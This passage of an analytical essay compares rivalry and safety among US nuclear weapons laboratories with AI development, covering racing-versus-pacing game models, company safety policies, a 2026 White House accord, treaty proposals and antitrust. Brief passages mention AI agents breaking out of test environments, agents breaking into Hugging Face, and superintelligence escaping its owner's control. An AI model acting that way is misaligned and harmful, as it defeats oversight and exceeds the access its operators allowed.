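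Competition could turn a laboratory against a safety feature, as it did with the B77, which was meant to be Livermore's first complete bomb. When the bomb's cost became a scandal in 1977, Livermore complained that Sandia's electrical system was pricing new weapons out of the market. Later reviews attributed the cost to the many new technologies used throughout the bomb.

Livermore then designed its own safety device for the detonators. Stevens considered the first version weak because a single event could bypass it. The next version responded to a unique signal, as Sandia's system did. In 1980 Livermore made it the first choice to replace one of Sandia's two strong links in a cruise missile warhead. Stevens saw this as an attempt to take over Sandia's work. It could also be an example of useful competition, in which one laboratory's criticism improved another's design.

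The laboratories sometimes worked together against the military, their customer. In 1974 and 1975 a Pentagon agency proposed loading more plutonium weapons onto each transport aircraft, arguing that fewer flights would mean fewer crashes and save about $18 million a year. Experts from all three laboratories replied that a crash would do more harm with more plutonium on board, and the Pentagon shelved the plan. In June 1975 Los Alamos and Livermore jointly reported that their new calculations might reveal a danger in the way the services stored weapons, even though the report could embarrass both laboratories.

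The Drell panel considered rivalry so useful that it wanted the government to keep two fully independent design teams, with each laboratory leading the safety review of the other's weapons. A competing laboratory has the knowledge to find faults and a motive to look for them, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Two laboratories that review each other for decades may also become lenient. The panel wanted Sandia and a Pentagon agency to have leading roles in the reviews too, which would have limited exaggeration.

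Both laboratories also had an interest in more work. Supporters of continued nuclear testing argued that it was needed to improve safety. Members of Congress who wanted a test ban asked Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, for a separate assessment, and *Nuclear warhead safety* (1991) reprints his safety grades for each weapon. They could have obtained this second opinion without a rival laboratory, since it came from a dissenter inside one laboratory.

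Rivalry between the laboratories seems to have helped safety when someone paid them to find each other's mistakes, and hurt it when they competed on performance or cost. The customer's demands probably mattered more than either kind of rivalry. Livermore's warhead for the Air Force's MX missile used insensitive explosive, while Los Alamos's W88 for the Navy did not. Sandia campaigned longest for safety. Because it supplied parts for both laboratories' weapons, it could make electrical isolation the standard for new designs, so neither laboratory could gain an advantage by leaving it out.

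### Sagan, Schlosser and their critics

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan asks whether any organisation could manage nuclear weapons without a serious accident. According to high reliability theory, good training, backup systems and a strong safety culture can make dangerous work very safe. According to Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and that leave little time to respond. Sagan finds more support for Perrow's theory in the history of American nuclear forces. He adds that organisations learn slowly because their members protect their own interests and hide mistakes.

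He also argues that backup systems can create new dangers. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if commanders suddenly lost contact with the base, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed near the base. If it had hit the radar and its bombs had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet strike.

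The same reasoning applies to Sandia's strong links. The one-in-a-million figure assumes that they fail independently. If one accident in 100,000 crushed both at once, the risk would be 11 in a million. The Drell panel likewise warned that nobody could confirm such small probabilities for every possible accident.

Todd La Porte, a leading high reliability theorist, replied that Sagan had turned his group's work into a straw man. He said the group had studied how some organisations achieve unusually good records and had never promised that these organisations could prevent every accident. The best evidence against Sagan's pessimism is that no American weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. But the Pentagon has acknowledged only 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. Even if all 32 had put a complete weapon at risk, which they did not, a record of no explosions would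 be compatible with a risk of up to about 9 percent per accident, at the 95 percent confidence level. That is too few accidents to show whether the weapons met a standard of one in a million.

Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) made Peurifoy's campaign widely known. It also describes how two hydrogen bombs fell near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 when a bomber broke up. Schlosser treats this as a near disaster because one bomb went through most of its arming steps and a single switch prevented it from detonating. Defenders of the design answer that the switch was there for that purpose, so the disagreement is about how likely it was to fail. A Sandia safety supervisor who reviewed the accident in 1969 thought a short circuit could plausibly have bypassed the switch, which supports Schlosser's view.

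Sagan's account of slow learning fits the SRAM-A, which stayed on alert for almost 16 years after the first warnings, but it fits new weapons less well. The military learned much faster when safety came with a weapon it already wanted. The first bomb with electrical isolation entered service in 1977, five years after Sandia developed the system.

### Where AI developers are in a different position

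The nuclear laboratories could sell to only one customer, so when the Pentagon refused a retrofit, Sandia could only try to persuade someone more powerful. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because most of its revenue came from other customers. But Sandia supplied a part that every weapon needed and could refuse to leave it out. No AI company supplies such a part for every frontier model, so a common rule for AI has to come from an agreement or a law.

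The publicly owned laboratories had no investors, but they still competed for work and feared embarrassment. Public ownership may have helped Peurifoy's campaign last, since he could keep making the same case until he retired in 1991 without a rival company offering him a job. Secrecy made his task harder because Congress and the public could not press for changes they had not heard of.

The nuclear and AI cases differ most in the evidence available. Sandia's engineers could burn a circuit board, measure where the current went and show an officer the result. AI testers can also demonstrate some failures, such as agents that break out of a test environment. But nuclear experts agreed that an accidental nuclear explosion was physically possible and knew which parts had to fail, while AI experts still dispute how an AI system might cause a catastrophe on that scale. An AI developer that asks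 for a costly safeguard therefore has to persuade its patron both that the danger exists and that the safeguard works.

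## Agreements to slow down, among companies and among states

No AI company can impose a safeguard on the whole industry the way Sandia could, so the companies would have to agree to slow down, or governments would have to make them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down together without government intervention. The answer depends mainly on how dangerous the race is and how soon each firm would notice that the other had sped up.

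### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the model, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as it can go), and can change it at any time. The frontier is the capability of the leading firm. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or in institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

A disaster is possible only when the frontier is above the threshold. It can then happen at any moment, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the frontier gets further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because systems already above the threshold stay in use until safety catches up.

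A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profit at the rate

*e^(αA − βB)*

Its own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate *β*.

Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant *λ*. If both race, their profits grow at the rate *α − β* until a disaster happens. If both pace, which here means moving at speed *g* along the threshold, profits grow only at *g(α − β)*, but there is no danger. Pacing therefore costs each firm *(1 − g)(α − β)* in growth and saves it *λ* in hazard. Both prefer pacing if

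*λ > (1 − g)(α − β)*

When the hazard is below this level, no promise to pace forever will last. A firm that breaks the promise by racing faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much, whatever its rival does.

But preferring a joint slowdown doesn't mean that a firm will slow down first. Suppose one firm is ahead, and its rival will race no matter what. If the leader stays on the threshold, it avoids the danger until the rival catches up. It gives up *(1 − g)α* in growth, and gets nothing back through *β* because the rival hasn't slowed. Racing is still its best reply if

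*λ ≤ (1 − g)α*

Between the two cutoffs, the firms may end up either racing or pacing. Above the upper cutoff, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to always race, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

The table gives the cutoffs for invented values of *α* (0.6) and *β* (0.4), with time in years. A firm's profit then grows at 60 percent a year if it races alone and 20 percent if both race.

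| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Racing only | Racing or pacing | Pacing, but not permanent racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Hazard below 16% a year | 16% to 48% | Above 48% |
| 0.5 | Below 10% | 10% to 30% | Above 30% |
| 0.8 | Below 4% | 4% to 12% | Above 12% |

The middle range has a width of *(1 − g)β*. The more each firm's progress hurts the other, the more likely they are to get stuck in a race neither wants. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, which makes an agreement easier to keep and gives a patron another reason to fund safety research. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, a race remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

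Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle range in which the leader starts on the threshold, its rival is slightly behind, and the leader's decision depends entirely on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. If it expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down first earns it about 1.5 percent less than racing at once, so it races. If it expects the rival to pace, slowing down leads to permanent safety.

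An agreement also has to start early enough. Once safety is too far behind the frontier, waiting for it to catch up would take so long, and be so dangerous, that the leader prefers to keep racing and hold its lead. In practice, nobody can observe the point where this happens, and companies may not agree that they have passed it until after an accident.

The model includes only two firms, and neither can speed up safety by spending on it. It also counts a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

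### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the first version of the model, each firm can see what the other is doing. In the second, a firm's progress stays secret until it deploys the result, after a fixed lag. During the lag, a firm that breaks the agreement builds a lead that its rival can't undo. If *g* is 0.5 and the lag is eight months, the firm that cheats is four months of full-speed development ahead by the time its rival notices.

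To sustain pacing, each firm promises to race if it catches the other speeding up. That threat deters cheating only if the lag before detection is short enough. With the invented numbers above, *g* at 0.5 and a discount rate of 25 percent a year, the longest lag at which an agreement holds is about four months when the hazard is 11 percent a year, eight months when it is 12 percent, and more than three and a half years when it is 20 percent. No lag is short enough if the hazard is below the lower cutoff. Pacing holds at any lag once the hazard is above the upper cutoff, because racing is then too dangerous to be worth the lead.

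Companies that are only months apart would probably worry about a four-month advantage. An evaluator who works inside each company and can see its unreleased models would shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to this kind of openness. But the evaluator would have to be able to tell the other company, because reporting only to the host's managers would not shorten the lag.

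In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where information usually raised the risk, the teams couldn't respond to each other. Here, each firm stays slow because its rival could respond if it sped up.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's original safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. This pledge, which people often describe as unconditional, gained an exception in October 2024. A note to the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic publicly acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

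In February 2026 a new version of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This weakened its promise considerably, because leading companies are seldom far apart and each can believe it is not ahead.

The new rule has some logic. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader also waits while the follower races, since only the leader's speed affects the danger. But when the follower catches up, both firms keep to the slower pace, whereas a company that pauses only while it is well ahead would start racing again. The rule also assumes that a follower's system does no harm, which is doubtful if a slightly weaker model can still help someone build a weapon.

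OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar clause since April 2025. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Such a clause can deter a rival that benefits from OpenAI's caution, much as the threat to race does in the model. It can also start a race if OpenAI misjudges what the rival has done. Confirming the facts first makes that mistake less likely but delays the response. A better clause would also set out when OpenAI would restore its safeguards, because otherwise one careless release by any developer could lower standards permanently.

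The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wanted a joint means of slowing down, but didn't ask any company to stop. In the model, such a means would consist of better monitoring and a shared expectation that others will comply. The list of signatories had grown to 1,386 by mid-September.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. But Mark Zuckerberg, according to ETV Bharat, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had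 delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

Altman's promise is the most useful of these responses because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has given the evaluators access. A general statement of support is easy to make. It can still matter if the companies are in the middle range, where each needs a reason to expect restraint from the others, but it will change nothing if they are in the racing-only range.

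### What the White House Accord says

Seventeen days after the essay, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is a single page, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It calls for "robust internal processes and controls" and describes four layers of them, which National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out:

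| Layer | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended access to other systems |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work |
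| Board committee | Oversee the auditors' reports and make sure that the company deals with what they find |

The companies also agree to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It doesn't name the auditors or describe in detail what they must test. Gan quotes it as allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

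Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the Accord a positive step in many ways. National Law Review makes the practical case that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own controls and that a detailed government rulebook could soon be out of date. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules about who may audit would probably bring it business. The question is still a good one, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one.

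Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (about 1 February 2027). The force is also considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for harm, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

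Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies will also announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by then. They must adopt minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for adopting the standards they will check.

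A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that falsely claimed to have an independent audit would risk FTC action. The commission is already investigating several AI companies. This helps enforce a company's public statements, but a company can reduce its risk by saying less.

Tam notes in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and that several bipartisan bills in Congress would mandate audits or let officials shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November.

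### Audits without a speed limit

The Accord doesn't regulate how fast companies may develop AI. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because a lab that speeds up still improves its odds of winning as much as before. Gan's model has three racing labs and assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at the start. In this model, audits can help only by making labs do more safety research or by making that research more productive. The labs then give up part of the safety gain to go faster.

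| Change at every lab | Capability research by racing labs (% of compute) | Chance of catastrophe, racing (%) | Chance under a common rule on speed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (5% of compute for safety) | 50 | 75 | 6 |
| 10% of compute for safety | 59 | 68 | 5 |
| 25% of compute for safety | 75 | 54 | 4 |
| Safety research 25% more productive | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| Safety research twice as productive | 95 | 44 | 4 |

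Doubling the productivity of safety research would lower the risk to 32 percent if the labs kept to their original speed, but because they race harder, the risk falls only to 44 percent. Across the cases Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain from more productive safety research.

The same table supports a reply to Gan. Raising the safety share to 25 percent of compute removes 21 points of risk, nearly a third of what the common rule would remove at the original safety share. That is slightly more than Gan finds when only one lab restrains itself, and companies might accept it more readily than a limit on speed. However, the Accord does not require them to increase the safety share fivefold, and an audit checks only whether existing controls work.

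Audits could also slow a company down directly, which Gan's model leaves out. A company would lose time if an auditor found a serious fault and the board committee refused to release the AI model until staff fixed it. That depends on how the committee responds to a bad report. In a stricter system, included in the AI Futures Project's worked example, outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it. The project judges that this would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Both numbers are judgments, but it makes sense that an audit would achieve more when failing it has a fixed consequence.

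Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, which appears to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh. But the labs in Gan's model can't change course later, so they can't punish a lab that cheats. Real companies can respond to each other, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's result more relevant to a pledge, but only if the companies find out about cheating in time. The Accord doesn't require them to publish audit results. If it did, or if the auditors could at least confirm how much compute each company was using for capability research, the audits could help support a later agreement on speed.

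### When the racers are states

A company that cheats on an agreement can be taken to court, but no court can force the United States or China to slow down. Each country would have to rely on what it can observe the other doing and on how it could respond to cheating.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, examines what states should know about each other. In its model, a state has less reason to cut corners on safety when it learns that it is far ahead or hopelessly behind, and more reason when it learns that the race is close.

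Sharing information about who is ahead can raise or lower the risk of disaster, as an invented example shows. Suppose two states that know nothing about each other take enough risks to create a 20 percent chance of disaster. If they learn that one is far ahead, the chance falls to 2 percent, and if they learn that the race is close, it rises to 35 percent. Sharing therefore lowers the average chance to 18.5 percent if half of all such races are close, but raises it to 25.1 percent if 70 percent are close. Sharing is most dangerous when a small lead is likely to decide the outcome.

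Inspectors could report whether each state has stayed within an agreed limit without publishing who is ahead. States would then have the information they need to trust each other without learning what is most likely to make them hurry.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines the state that is behind in a race to develop a technology. A state that waits can learn to make the technology safer, but the laggard may lose the race by waiting. It therefore has more reason than the leader to use the technology before it is safe.

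Suppose a laggard can either deploy a system now, with a 30 percent chance of disaster, or let the leader finish, with a 5 percent chance. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the laggard values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and the leader's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the two. Deploying now is worth 0.7 to the laggard and waiting is worth 0.95(1 − *e*), so it deploys if *e* is more than about 0.26.

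Now suppose new safety research lowers the danger of deploying early from 30 to 20 percent. Deploying becomes worth 0.8, and the laggard does it if *e* is more than about 0.16. A laggard whose *e* is 0.2 would have waited before the research, leaving a 5 percent risk, but now deploys and takes a 20 percent risk. Safety research can therefore make the outcome worse when it mainly helps the state with the most reason to gamble. Lower enmity or a credible promise that the leader will share the benefits would make waiting more attractive.

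These results qualify those of Fudenberg and Koh, who think their model might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In that model, a follower that races adds no danger until it reaches the front. But if a lagging state's careless system can cause a disaster on its own, an agreement has to set a safety standard for the follower as well as a speed limit for the leader.

### The case for a moratorium

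A more ambitious proposal is to stop work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until someone knows how to build it safely. Supporters argue that stopping serves each country's own interests, so it doesn't require trust in the other side's goodwill.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that each side in a race to build superintelligence would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. They point out that people usually justify a race by saying that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power. If that is true, a rival might start a war to keep the other side from getting it, and a system that powerful might escape its owner's control. The winner's own government could also use the system to escape democratic checks. The usual reason for racing therefore implies that the race is very dangerous for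 the winner.

In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this places the two countries in the middle range or above it. A sceptic can accept the logic but think the danger is lower. With safety advancing at half the maximum speed and the invented numbers above, pacing requires a hazard of at least 10 percent a year. If Washington believes the hazard is 15 percent and Beijing believes it is 5, Beijing has no reason to comply, however good the inspections are. Evidence of danger that both governments accept may therefore do more for an agreement than another declaration would.

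The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic if anyone builds it soon, has drafted a treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would cover any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. This low limit is meant to prevent the training of superintelligence while exempting most household use. A technical body would track chips, evaluate models and supervise research controls. In an emergency, its head could change key thresholds for up to thirty days.

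An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously on budgets, policies and challenge inspections (inspections of suspected violations). As MIRI describes it, each country could therefore block an inspection of itself. This veto would make the treaty easier to sign, but inspections that the suspect can block aren't much use for finding hidden data centres. They might still help a little, because the other country could take a refusal as a sign of cheating and prepare to leave the treaty.

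Leaving the agreement and racing again is a poor punishment for cheating if racing could kill everyone. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals that rely instead on threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres, one by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang and the other by the AI Futures Project. Sabotage could stop a cheat without requiring the other country to build anything dangerous. But it could start a war, and a government that acted on bad intelligence would be attacking a country that had kept its word.

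### How China funds and directs its developers

An agreement between governments would work only if each could control its own developers. The Chinese state has many ways to influence AI companies, though much of their work is privately funded. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, grew out of a hedge fund that financed its early models. Alibaba and ByteDance can fund their models from their large consumer businesses.

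In China, state money for AI comes from several levels of government. In January 2025, state investors created a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Two months later, officials announced a venture fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan over twenty years for AI and other technologies. That same month, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, took investment from state-owned firms in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Shanghai has offered companies vouchers to cover part of their computing costs. The national AI fund is only about 2 percent of what Anthropic alone has promised to pay for chips and servers, so direct grants would be a poor measure of how fast China can develop AI.

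The Chinese government also regulates developers. Since August 2023, national rules have applied to companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public, and services that could influence public opinion must be registered and undergo a security assessment. Much of this review concerns political content rather than preventing catastrophe. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, which are closer to those of American developers.

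China's national plans mostly promote speed and wide use. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 percent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Officials have also pressed companies to use Chinese chips, even though Nvidia's are better for some work. This may slow the companies down, but its purpose is to make China less dependent on American suppliers, not to pace AI development.

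The Chinese government could probably impose a common rule on its developers more quickly than the US government could, since it already decides which services may reach the public. But it has shown much less interest in limiting capability research. Local governments that have invested in a developer might also resist a rule that lowered the value of their stake.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

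American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but announced no agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither country wanted to give AI that control, and they set up no system to verify it.

After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the subject. Axios reported that Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November. Neither side announced a limit on training, compute or model releases.

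An incident channel can still be useful. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a system in the other, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick explanation could stop officials from treating an accident as an attack. The channel would also help under a future agreement, when a false alarm could set off a new race. But it wouldn't show either side what the other was training in secret, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on that information.

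The talks could contribute more by comparing evidence of danger. If testers from both countries ran the same experiment on their own models and found the same fault, each government would have less reason to suspect the other of exaggerating the risk to slow it down. The countries could do this without exchanging model weights or revealing who was ahead.

### Whether a slowdown protects incumbents

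Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Horowitz's firm has invested in AI start-ups, but the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has a similar worry. According to Baker Botts, he warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat".

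In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that advance together both earn more, so they slow down only because they fear a disaster. But the model assumes that development costs nothing, while real developers spend billions on it. They could save much of that money if they all agreed to do less research and customers kept paying for existing models. This gives them a reason to slow down even when the danger is low.

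A rule's design affects how much it helps incumbents. A limit on the most advanced AI systems lets smaller companies keep developing until they catch up, as the follower does in the model. An expensive licence, or a limit on every developer's growth, would protect whoever is already ahead.

Anthropic's draft federal bill is meant to avoid this problem by covering only the largest developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind the bill applies to companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Companies below those limits would not bear the costs. Covered developers would have to accept regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, who would report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

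Other parts of the draft bill would benefit Anthropic. It would override some state laws. Only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The administration has already restricted Anthropic's models, so the company has obvious reasons to want such limits on officials. The bill doesn't set a speed limit either, so Gan's objection to the Accord also applies to it.

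Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree privately to slow down. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. Plaintiffs could cite both cases against an AI company that promised its rivals to do less research, even if its reasons were sincere.

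Companies have more freedom to cooperate on safety standards. Gan notes that, under a law on joint research, the Justice Department weighs the benefits of qualifying standards work against any harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Gan's results support treating agreements on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but they don't show that an exemption would be harmless. The regular meetings under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns even though they are about safety controls.

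The companies could reduce the legal risk by asking the government to set the limit, since American law generally protects joint lobbying, even by competitors. Officials could then hear from start-ups and customers before deciding how fast the largest developers may go.
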